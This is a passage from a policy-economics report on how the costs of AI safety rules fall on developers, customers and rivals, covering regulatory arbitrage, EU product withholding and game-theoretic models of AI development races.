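Imports can also replace local production without any company moving. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* summarises a simulation by Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan of a carbon price on American cement, which extended the model behind Ryan's study of entry costs. In the simulation, when producers had to buy all their permits at $30 a tonne, the country lost $18 billion, even after counting the benefit of lower emissions. Some producers closed, the rest had more power over prices, and equally dirty imports replaced much of the lost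 output.

The losses depended on how easily imports could reach a market. In 2006, imports supplied about two-thirds of the cement in the Seattle area and none in Denver. If each tonne of carbon did $45 of damage, the best carbon price in the simulation was $5 on the coast and $15 inland. A matching charge on imports raised the best coastal price to $25.

An AI service is closer to coastal cement, since a customer can buy it from almost anywhere. But the simulation assumed that any extra imports came from extra foreign production, and a foreign AI developer with no spare chips could not increase its output.

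### Clinical trials that moved for speed

Delay seems to be an important reason drug companies have moved clinical trials. pharmaphorum's *Europe's share of clinical trials falling, with China rising* reports that Europe's share of company-sponsored trials fell from 18% in 2018 to about 12% in 2023, while China's doubled to 18%. The underlying study attributes China's rise partly to simpler regulation. *EU lagging US and China on clinical trials* (Iraola Iribarren, 2024) also describes companies looking to the United States and Asia for speed.

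The American share of all trials also fell, from 21% in 2015 to 15% in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures cited in EMARKETER's *Biotech and pharma consider moving early drug trials outside US*. India's share rose from 4% to 19%, which EMARKETER links to its large, diverse population, low costs and government support. Australia is popular for early trials because a company can begin within 70 days of finishing its plan, according to DCRI's *As Early-Phase Trials Move Overseas, Experts Urge the U.S. to Act*.

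None of these sources estimates how much of the change regulation caused. A country's share of trials can also fall while its number of trials rises. If the worldwide number of trials doubled while the American share fell from 21% to 15%, the number of American trials would rise by 43%. EFPIA, the drug industry's European trade association, reports that the number of trials fell in most EU countries. EFPIA helped produce the European figures and uses them to argue against extra national rules, so it has an interest in blaming regulation.

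A company that runs its drug trial in Australia to avoid a slow start must still satisfy the FDA before it can sell the drug in the United States. If local approval of experiments is slow, an AI developer might similarly run them abroad and sell the resulting model at home.

### Banks and foreign branches

Money moves more easily than factories or patients, and bank lending seems to respond to differences in regulation. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied the loans and investments that banks from 26 countries held in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. These holdings grew by an average of 2.9% a year, and growth was about 2.25 percentage points higher in the country with the loosest limits on what banks may do than in the one with the tightest, other things being equal.

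Loose rules attracted much more money when the receiving country was rich and protected property and lenders well. A typical difference in lenders' legal rights was associated with 6 points of extra growth, compared with about 1 point for a typical difference in capital rules. Houston and colleagues controlled for many other influences, but governments may also change their rules in response to money flows, so the figures are not firm estimates of causal effects.

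Banks also tend to buy other banks in countries with weaker regulation than their own. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross‐Border Bank Acquisitions* finds this pattern in 916 cross-border deals between 1995 and 2012. Share prices rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country, and the paper treats this as evidence that the deals were mostly benign. But investors' gains do not show that depositors or taxpayers were safer.

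The clearest measurement comes from Britain, where regulators set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, from 8% to 23%, while branches of foreign banks followed their home countries' rules. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) used this difference to study lending between 1998 and 2007. British regulators based the minimums mainly on how a bank was organised rather than on its lending prospects, so changes in them worked somewhat like an experiment.

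When a higher requirement reduced the growth of regulated banks' lending by 1%, foreign branches increased theirs by about 3%. The branches were much smaller, with average lending of £630 million compared with £9.5 billion. There were also more of them, 173 compared with 104 regulated banks. Together they replaced about a third of the lost lending:

3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

The true leakage was probably higher, because companies could also borrow directly from abroad or issue bonds. Nobody had to relocate, because foreign competitors were already in the country, knew the borrowers and had money to lend. American companies that host Chinese open-weight models are in a similar position, but they need spare chips rather than spare money.

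### What ties AI developers to a place

An AI developer's most valuable product is easy to move. A model with two trillion one-byte parameters would take less than half an hour to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Customers can also easily use a distant data centre, since a signal takes only about a tenth of a second to travel from San Francisco to Frankfurt and back.

Chips and power are harder to move. A large training run needs thousands of chips, and the data centre that houses them can draw as much electricity as a city. Developers also commit to buildings and computing contracts years ahead. The best site is therefore often the one that can get power soonest, whichever country it is in. For example, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would help develop a large data centre in Abu Dhabi.

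Building data centres abroad would not help a developer avoid the current safety laws. California defines a frontier developer by how much computation went into a model, regardless of where the chips were. A developer could avoid a rule on electricity use or building permits by choosing another site, so that kind of rule could cause data centres to move.

Export controls further limit where developers could move. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. It has also required licences for exports to some other countries. An American developer trying to escape regulation at home could therefore need US government permission to equip a data centre abroad.

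Staff are probably the strongest reason for a developer to keep its headquarters where it is. Researchers have families, visas and other possible employers nearby, so a developer that left San Francisco could lose some of its best people to rivals that stayed. Investors are less of an obstacle because they can fund a company in another country, though they may prefer familiar courts and company law. Frontier research can also succeed elsewhere, as it has at Google DeepMind in London. For an established developer, opening a foreign office is therefore more plausible than relocating entirely.

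Relocating within the United States is easier than moving abroad, but the motive can be hard to identify. In July 2024, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, and he blamed a state law about gender identity in schools. If a similar announcement had come after SB 53, critics could easily have attributed it to AI regulation. There would be better evidence that a rule caused a move if a developer relocated the work the rule covered and no longer had to comply as a result. Developers have little opportunity to avoid SB 53 this way because its duties don't depend on having a California headquarters, although courts might limit how far the state can regulate companies based elsewhere.

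### AI products delayed or withheld in Europe

Withholding a product is the easiest of the four responses because a developer can often do it by blocking users in certain countries. Several companies have done this in the EU.

Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU. The Irish privacy regulator said Google had not given it enough information, and Bard did not reach the EU until July. Meta postponed the EU launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, after the same regulator asked it to wait before training models on Europeans' public posts. The assistant arrived in March 2025 with fewer features. Apple said in June 2024 that the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, would delay its Apple Intelligence features there. They reached European iPhones the following spring, about five months after their American launch.

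Meta went further with its multimodal Llama models, which can process images as well as text. In July 2024 it said it would not release them in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2 then excluded people and companies based in the EU from using those models directly.

The reasons companies gave mainly concern personal data, competition and legal uncertainty. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so developers could have anticipated them in 2024 but did not yet have to meet them. The cases show that companies will hold a product back from a market as large as the EU, but they are not evidence that testing or incident reporting requirements lead companies to do so. Companies also have a reason to blame the regulator publicly, because disappointed customers may then press for looser rules.

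A developer can profit from delaying a launch even when it would not profit from leaving the market. Suppose compliance would cost $30 million immediately but only $10 million in six months, once regulators have published guidance. If the developer earns $3 million a month in that market, waiting costs it $18 million and saves $20 million, so it waits. If it earned $5 million a month, it would launch at once. Clearer guidance could therefore prevent some delays without weakening the rules.

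Customers lose from a delay too, including those who would have bought from a rival. In the earlier example, having three sellers instead of four raised the price from $9 to $10 and cost customers $15.5 million. If one seller withdraws, the effect is the same, at least until another enters.

### Rules on sales and rules on location

A rule can apply to products sold in a country or to work done there. The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A French developer that moved to California would still have to comply if it sold in France, and so would a Chinese developer.

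Evidence from banking suggests that the distinction matters. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2016), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Action*, found that foreign banks lent more after a country tightened its capital requirements, but not after it tightened its lending standards. This is probably because lending standards, such as a limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home, can apply to every loan in the country, while capital requirements apply to the bank, and a foreign branch may be exempt from them. The charge on imports in the cement simulation worked like the lending standards, because it made foreign producers pay for their carbon too.

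Rules on sales do not cover a developer that trains a dangerous model abroad and never sells it in the regulated country. They are also hard to enforce against open-weight models, which anyone can download. A government worried about model theft or accidents during internal use would need rules on where the work happens or an agreement with the countries that host it.

A large market's rules can also spread abroad without any agreement between countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Global companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because they want to keep selling in the EU and find it cheaper to make one version of a product than two. The effect is strongest when the market is too valuable to leave and the product is hard to adapt for different markets.

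Some AI safety measures are easier than others for a developer to limit to one market. Removing hacking material from the training data changes the model for everyone, unless the developer pays to train a second one. A published safety framework is also available worldwide. But a filter can run only on requests from regulated countries. If a filter costs 10 cents per million tokens and the developer sells 400 trillion tokens a year elsewhere, running it everywhere would add $40 million to the developer's annual costs. The developer would do this if keeping two systems cost $50 million, but not if it cost $25 million.

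When a developer applies a measure everywhere, customers outside the regulated market help pay for it and may benefit from it. This doesn't happen if the developer instead withholds its product from the regulated market, as Meta did with its multimodal models.

Rules also spread when other governments copy them. Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Each new law leaves developers with fewer places where they could move to avoid such rules.

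### What Chinese developers could gain

Foreign rivals could gain even if no American developer moved. Suppose American developers run a monitoring model on all their sales worldwide, and their Chinese rivals do not. In a market like the four-firm example, with two covered and two exempt firms, if monitoring costs 10 cents per million tokens, each covered firm would lose 12 cents per million tokens sold and each exempt firm would gain 8 cents. A rule on sales in the United States or Europe would not prevent these gains and losses in Brazil or India.

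The effect on Chinese developers' sales would probably be small at that cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro sells for $10 per million output tokens, compared with $40 for the top American models. A customer who cares mainly about price can already save $30 by choosing Kimi, and another 10 cents in savings would persuade few more to switch. Blocked requests could matter more, since a security tester may leave over a refusal whatever the price.

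Chinese developers also have constraints. Moonshot chose to remove hacking material from Kimi. Since August 2023, China has regulated generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, and some must pass a security assessment. These rules add less to Chinese developers' costs when they compete abroad. Limited access to advanced chips may hold back their foreign sales more, although foreign companies can host Chinese open-weight models on their own chips.

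Rules that delay models help rivals more. By Raschka's measure, Kimi was about three months behind the best American models on sale in early December. If the United States made its developers wait six months before releasing each new model, and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the best model on sale could be Chinese for about three months or longer at a time. American companies would lose sales, and some customers might never return.

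Even so, the United States would not necessarily have lost its lead in capability. If the rule delayed only the release, American developers would still have the better models internally and could use them for research. A rule that stopped training would slow model development, but the setback could be shorter than the pause itself, as forecasters expected of Anthropic's six-week delay.

Lost sales can eventually weaken a developer's research, because they leave less money for chips. Suppose a developer loses 5% of its revenue and cuts the computing power for its next model by 5%. If the computing power used for leading models grows fourfold each year, the developer falls behind by about two weeks:

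ln(1/0.95) / ln(4) ≈ 0.037 years

Investors might cover the shortfall and prevent any lag. But if they expected the losses to grow, they might withdraw, and the lag could become much longer than two weeks.

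## How safety costs affect a race between developers

A safety rule can reduce a developer's sales, computing power or available time, all of which affect how soon it can build its next model. If developers are racing to be first, these costs may also change the risks they are willing to take. Economists' models suggest that a cost eases the race when it makes leadership less valuable or slows every developer at once. It helps much less when only one developer bears it, and it can backfire when it leaves developers with less to lose. Nobody has estimated these models from developers' behaviour, so they show possible effects without measuring their size.

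### Thinner margins or a smaller prize

The argument that safety costs make a race more dangerous has four premises. Customers will not pay the whole cost of a rule, so developers' margins fall. A developer with thinner margins has to cut spending somewhere. It would fall behind in the race if it cut research, but not if it cut safety work that the law doesn't require. Once one developer cuts this safety work, its rivals must do the same or fall behind.

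The last premise is the "race to the bottom". *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which precautions slow firms down. Each firm can improve its chance of winning by dropping some precautions, which encourages its competitors to do the same. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), every company ends up investing less in safety than it would prefer, and their relative positions hardly change.

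The opposite argument is that a safety rule makes coming first worth less, because whichever developer ends up ahead will bear part of the rule's cost. Developers therefore spend less on speed. If the rule also delays every model or makes computing power more expensive, they all slow down together and none loses its place. Safety researchers then have more time to catch up.

Both arguments can be right, because they describe different costs. Suppose a developer expects $10 billion in future profits if it develops its next model carefully. Rushing would raise this to $11 billion, but with a 10% chance of a disaster that wiped out all of the profits. Rushing is therefore worth $9.9 billion on average, so the developer is careful. The table adds three possible safety costs.

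| Safety cost | Profit if careful (billions) | Profit if rushed, without a disaster (billions) | Average profit if rushed (billions) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.0 | $11.0 | $9.9 | Careful |
| $2 billion, however it develops the model | $8.0 | $9.0 | $8.1 | Rush |
| 20% of all profits | $8.0 | $8.8 | $7.9 | Careful |
| Half of the extra profit from rushing | $10.0 | $10.5 | $9.5 | Careful |

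The $2 billion cost leaves the developer with less to lose, but it could still gain $1 billion by rushing, so it now takes the risk. A cost that takes the same share of profits whether or not the developer rushes doesn't change the choice, while one that falls on the extra profit from speed makes rushing even less attractive. Current laws would hardly affect this calculation, because their reporting duties cost far less than $2 billion.

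The premise that thin margins force cuts is doubtful for companies that spend investors' money. Anthropic, for example, delayed its training run just after a quarter with an operating loss. The argument is stronger for a developer that cannot raise more money.

Safety requirements could shrink the prize for winning the race even if the winner passed much of their cost on to customers. Each dollar added to a monopolist's marginal cost reduces its profit by about a dollar per unit sold, regardless of how much it raises its price.

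### The safety tax

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) takes the term "safety tax" from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The safety tax, also called the "alignment tax", is the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent system that isn't. If a safe model costs $110 million to develop and an equally capable unsafe one costs $100 million, the safety tax is $10 million. The tax can also take the form of lower performance or delay.

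The safety tax differs from the cost of complying with a safety law. A careful developer incurs the tax even where no law exists, while an incident report required by law costs money without making the model itself safer. A law affects the race most when it makes every developer incur a safety tax that some would otherwise have avoided.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the tax with ordinary safety testing, which standard models of research treat as a fixed cost or a delay before a product goes on sale. In a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), testing may also determine whether the winner gets something valuable or causes a disaster. The paper argues that developers are deliberately minimising the tax, citing the closure of safety teams at major labs. These closures are weak evidence of motive, because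 a company can close a team for other reasons or move its work elsewhere.

The safety tax can also be small or even negative. Few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but often crashed, so carmakers have to invest in safety to compete.

### When more expensive computing power improves safety

Jensen and colleagues model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Write X_p for the amount that a developer uses for performance and X_s for the amount it uses for safety. Its performance p and safety s are

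p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe, so a high θ means a large safety tax.

Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The number s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. The winner receives a fixed prize if nobody causes a disaster. Otherwise, every developer suffers a loss.

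Substituting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A / B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both uses of computing power by c, its safety odds are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, this exponent is negative, so reducing both uses by the same proportion makes the developer safer. Jensen and colleagues found that when the developers are identical, a higher price of computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

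In the main example, α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. Doubling performance then takes four times as much computing power. Keeping the better system equally safe takes 4^θ times as much computing power for safety, which is four times as much if θ = 1 and sixteen times as much if θ = 2.

Suppose two developers each start with four-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster, which gives a 64% chance that neither causes one. A large price rise then makes both cut the computing power they put into each use to a quarter, which halves their performance.

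| θ | Each developer's safety odds after the cut | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 to 1 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 to 1 | 55% |
| 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 5.7 to 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 8.0 to 1 | 79% |

The table assumes equal cuts to both uses, but developers in the full model choose how to divide what they buy. Jensen and colleagues solved that version numerically for many combinations of values and found the same dividing line, but they did not prove the result.

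Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that some measures of safety improve steadily with computing power, but that evidence doesn't show how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

Few safety requirements work like a rise in the price of computing power. A strict security standard for every data centre might have that effect, because it would add to the cost of each hour of chip time, whatever the chip was used for. A mandatory evaluation would not, and a requirement to spend more on safety would raise X_s directly.

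### Helping one developer

A government or a cloud company could instead make computing power cheaper for one developer. Jensen and colleagues found that a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, while a very large one makes it very unlikely.

A developer with a small subsidy still has to compete, so it buys more computing power for both performance and safety. If θ = 2 and it buys four times as much for each, its performance doubles but its safety odds halve. If the subsidy is large enough, its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop pursuing performance and use its cheap computing power for safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that valued better performance for its own sake might keep improving it even without rivals.

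A developer exempt from a costly safety rule gains an advantage because the rule raises its rivals' costs, whereas a subsidy would lower its own. In either case, a modest advantage may not be enough to end the race.

It is also hard to know which developer to help. If one developer is twice as productive as the other and θ is moderately high, halving the more productive developer's price is the best of the subsidies compared. At a higher θ, no subsidy is better. Helping the more safety-conscious developer can backfire, because its less careful rival may cut corners to keep up and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. If the careless developer received the help instead, it would feel less pressure, and its careful rival would give up less safety to compete.

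### The value of winning and the number of rivals

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that choose how much computing power to put into making their models more capable. The race begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Both figures are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not estimates.

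In the model, a developer will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the risk by enough. The required reduction in cumulative hazard, which for small changes is close to a reduction in probability, is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. A catastrophe would destroy every developer's business, but each developer counts only its own loss, so r is multiplied by N. The last term represents the incentive to win the prize, where κ measures how much a head start improves a developer's chance of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the required reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, developers would gain nothing by overtaking one another and would count the whole industry's losses, so a reduction of 0.25% a month would be enough.

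| Scenario | Share of computing power in capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| The prize is a third as large | 8% | 49% |
| One developer slows to 0.06% | 35% at each of its rivals | 57% |
| Every developer must put 25% into safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 8% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

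The smaller prize slows the race a great deal, as the prize argument predicts. However, the prize has to shrink relative to what every surviving developer would have anyway. If a cost reduced both the prize and the value of surviving by 10%, developers would race just as fast. If it reduced only the value of surviving, by 20%, the required monthly reduction in risk would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%, and developers would have more reason to race. This is the same problem as in the $2 billion example.

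A developer that slows down alone achieves only 27% of what a common rule setting the same pace would, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Voluntary safety work has a similar limit. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it doesn't restrict how fast they develop. In the model, such an accord can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but each developer still gains as much from speeding up as it would without one.

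In the model, compulsory safety spending also leads developers to race faster, because it makes speed less dangerous. When the share of computing power required for safety rises from 5% to 25%, the share used for research rises from 50% to 75%, which leaves none for customers. No real developer could survive for long without serving customers. Developers in the model give up customers because they earn nothing from them during the race, so the model probably exaggerates how much safety spending speeds up the race.

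The 6% chance of catastrophe under the common rule also calls for caution, because the rule would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69 by nearly stopping research, and Gan leaves foreign rivals out of this model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%.

More competitors make the race faster. With two developers, each puts 11% of its computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each puts in 95% and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar effect when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms. It also finds that when the number of firms in a market exceeds a certain threshold, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. A firm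 might do this because staying out wouldn't protect it from a disaster caused by a rival.

A safety cost that drives a developer out of the market could therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe while raising prices. In Gan's model, going from four developers to three lowers the chance of catastrophe from 81% to 75%. In the earlier pricing example, the same change raised the price from $9 to $10. A cost may instead take some of each firm's resources without driving any out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a cost always slows development, but whether it makes the resulting AI safer depends on the number of firms.

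Sharing research could remove the reason to race. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Releasing a model's weights shares much less, because the developer can keep its methods private and delay the release by months.

### When rivals restrain each other

Developers might slow down without a rule if each expects the others to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good.

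The outcome depends on the disaster rate h, the speed of safety research g as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and the profit rates a and b. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate b. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither firm could gain by changing only its own.

| Disaster rate | Equilibrium | With a = 40%, b = 20% and g = 0.5 |
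|---|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing | Below 10% a year |
| h between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 10% to 20% a year |
| h above (1 − g)a | Pacing | Above 20% a year |

Firms are "pacing" when they stay level with safety research, advancing only as fast as it does. In the example, both firms' profits would grow 10 percentage points a year faster if they raced instead, so they race if the disaster rate is lower than that. If one firm slows while its rival keeps racing, its profit grows 20 points a year more slowly, which it would accept only at a still higher disaster rate. Between these two limits, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both would do better if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

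Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research advanced at three-quarters of top speed, the limits in the example would fall to 5% and 10%. Patience also helps when risk grows as firms pull further ahead of safety research, because impatient firms give less weight to later dangers. A safety cost that made a developer desperate for quick profits could therefore encourage racing. A cost that took the same share of profit at every level of capability would leave both limits unchanged.

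Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a developer can use a model internally for six months before anyone else learns how capable it is, it can race for that long before its rival reacts. If safety research halves a developer's top speed, racing would gain it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the disaster rate is between the two limits, pacing lasts only if the delay before the rival reacts is short enough. Below the lower limit, pacing fails however short the delay is, and above the upper limit, it can last however long the delay is.

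Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by working inside developers. The summaries of internal risks that California requires might help less, because developers send them to the state, not to each other. Antitrust law may also limit what rivals can arrange among themselves.

### An experiment with a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people behave in a race by having pairs of online participants play technology companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front won a prize, but each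 unsafe choice a company made raised its risk of a setback that would cost it everything. Participants who always chose the unsafe option faced a setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those facing 60%, and participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

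The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants. After a round in which both players chose the safe option, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% (coefficient −0.296 for each step ahead, p = 0.048). If a participant level with the rival had a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe option, one a step behind would have a 57% chance. The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out participants' first choices (p = 0.113). The estimate also had the opposite sign for participants who had just chosen the unsafe option while their rival chose the safe one.

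The rival's last choice was a stronger predictor. After the rival made an unsafe choice, the odds of an unsafe response were more than 80% higher, which would take a 50% chance to about 65%. This fits the premise that cutting corners spreads from one developer to another, although Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates show associations, not causes.

The experiment's design may explain part of the effect of falling behind. Only a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose had little reason to be careful. In a real AI race, a disaster could also hurt the developers that lost. The experiment also didn't impose a safety cost on anyone, so it gives only indirect evidence about what a developer would do if a rule put it behind.

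### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Developers can devote more computing power to safety by using less of it to serve customers or to do capability research. Gan compares these choices in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, using the same 18-month scenario. The developer starts with 50% of its computing power devoted to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

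Customers get less service now if the developer takes capacity from them, and wait longer for better models if it takes capacity from research. In the second case, the developer also waits longer before it can free the half of its chips that research uses. How much that delay matters depends on how many of those chips could then serve customers.

Gan finds that if customers would receive more than 63.5% of computing power once the research was finished, they would lose so much from a delay that the developer should take the extra safety capacity from them now. If they would receive less, the developer should take it from capability research. Customers could receive 95% if all the freed chips could serve them, and would stay at 45% if none could.

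In the main calculation, customers give up the equivalent of 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. Devoting a steady 14.8% of computing power to safety reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 58%. Using the same total computing power for safety, but mostly at the start, reduces it to 51%, because early safety findings protect every later model. If the chance at full speed were 25%, the early approach would reduce it to 14%. These are conditional scenarios that assume safety research is very productive.

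The dividing line also depends on how customers value the service. If each further cut hurts them much more than the last, the line rises to 240%, so the capacity should come from research whatever happens later. If each further cut hurts them only slightly more, the line falls to 43%, and the capacity should come from customers even if they would gain no chips later. The short-run demand estimates from OpenRouter point strongly towards taking it from research.

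In Gan's model, research should supply the extra safety capacity whenever it takes more than 64% of computing spending. One developer may also meet this condition, since its accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to purposes other than paying customers. However, that 73% includes free users, the company's internal use and some safety work, so research's share could be below 64%.

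### Restraint between countries

A country that slows its own developers has to consider foreign ones, which its rules may not reach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower makes 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. The leader can therefore pause for a while without losing first place, but not indefinitely.

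Some domestic rules can increase the danger worldwide. In one version, a monthly limit on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the worldwide chance of one. The limit slows the leader most near the end of the race, so the follower can catch up when AI is already very capable.

The two countries could instead agree to pause together and monitor each other. The agreement can hold while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that cheated could advance faster as time passes, and monitoring has to improve. After two years, a follower that cheated would need less than six months to catch up, compared with 12 months at the start.

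In Gan's example, the agreement can last until about month 19. It can last until month 25 if both countries also do matching, verified safety research, or until month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot work even at the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these periods. Gan's dates depend on assumed national gains and monitoring costs, so they do not predict how long a real agreement would last.

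### Costs in cash, computing power and time

A one-off cash payment, such as an evaluation fee, doesn't change the race unless it leaves a developer short of money, because the developer gains as much as before by moving faster. A recurring fixed cost makes staying in business less valuable, so the developer has less to lose, but an annual audit costs far too little to make much difference. When customers bear most of a cost, developers keep most of the value of staying in business, so the race changes little.

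Safety requirements that use computing power can slow a developer directly. With Gan's 50/5/45 split, a monitoring model that used 5% of customers' capacity would need 2.25% of the total. If the developer took that computing power from capability research instead of from customers, the 18-month race would last about a week longer.

A developer loses part of its lead when a rule delays it alone. A rule that delays all developers equally leaves their order unchanged, but the delay may be shorter than it first appears. In Gan's model, halving every developer's research share would lengthen the race by only about four months, because the number of chips keeps growing. Extra time also reduces risk only if safety researchers use it well. If they learned nothing, a slower race would be more dangerous in the model, because people would be exposed to unsafe systems for longer.

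Developers' spending could show which argument about costs is closer to the truth. If thin margins lead to skimping, developers should cut voluntary safety work after a rule raises their costs, and those that struggle to raise money should cut the most. If a smaller prize eases the race, they should train new models less often or on fewer chips. Total safety spending would be a poor test because it could rise to meet the new rule even as developers cut voluntary work.

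## Designing rules with the division of costs in mind

Legislators who want safer AI face four choices that affect who pays: which companies have a duty, what form it takes, who funds the work, and how to apply the duty to every seller. The hardest trade-off is between fixed duties and duties that add a cost to each use. Fixed duties cost customers nothing at first but can drive firms out of the market. Per-use duties are less likely to do that, but customers pay most of the cost.

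### The developer or the companies that build on its model

Many customers use a frontier model only through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. A law can assign responsibility for safety to the developer, to the downstream company that adapts the model, or to both.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled this choice. In the simplest version, the developer first raises the model's safety to a level s₀, and one downstream company then raises it to s. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies split the revenue in proportions they agreed before either did any safety work. Each further improvement costs more than the last. With money in millions of dollars, one of their examples becomes

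revenue = 100 × s

developer's cost = 100 × s₀²

downstream company's cost = 100 × (s − s₀)²

The table applies their formulas to an equal split of the revenue.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's contribution | Downstream company's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit (millions) | Downstream company's profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18.8 | $18.8 |
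| 0.49 from the downstream company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | $24.5 | $0.5 |
| 1.00 from the downstream company | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | $41.4 | $0 |
| 0.50 from the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | $12.5 | $31.3 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1.00 from the downstream company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $25.0 | $25.0 |

The second row shows how a weak rule can backfire. Without a rule, if the developer did no safety work, the product's safety would be 0.25, because the downstream company would add only its usual amount. When the law requires the downstream company to bring the product to 0.49, the developer can stop its own work and save $6.25 million while losing only $0.5 million in revenue. The product becomes slightly less safe, and the downstream company loses nearly all its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some rule just below the existing level of safety always has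 this effect if both companies receive part of the revenue.

A strict rule on the downstream company alone makes the product safer, but the developer then contributes only enough to keep its partner in business. When the law covers both companies, each earns more than it did without a rule. Both would have liked to promise more safety work, but neither could trust the other to keep its promise. A company may therefore support regulation because it wants its partners to do more, even if the rule doesn't affect its rivals.

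*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one developer supplies several competing downstream companies, and all of them can buy training data that makes accidents less likely. In this setting, minimum safety levels, even weak ones, never reduce safety, whether they apply to the developer or to the downstream companies. Strict levels reduce profits, though, and could make downstream companies stop using the developer's model or drive the developer out of the market.

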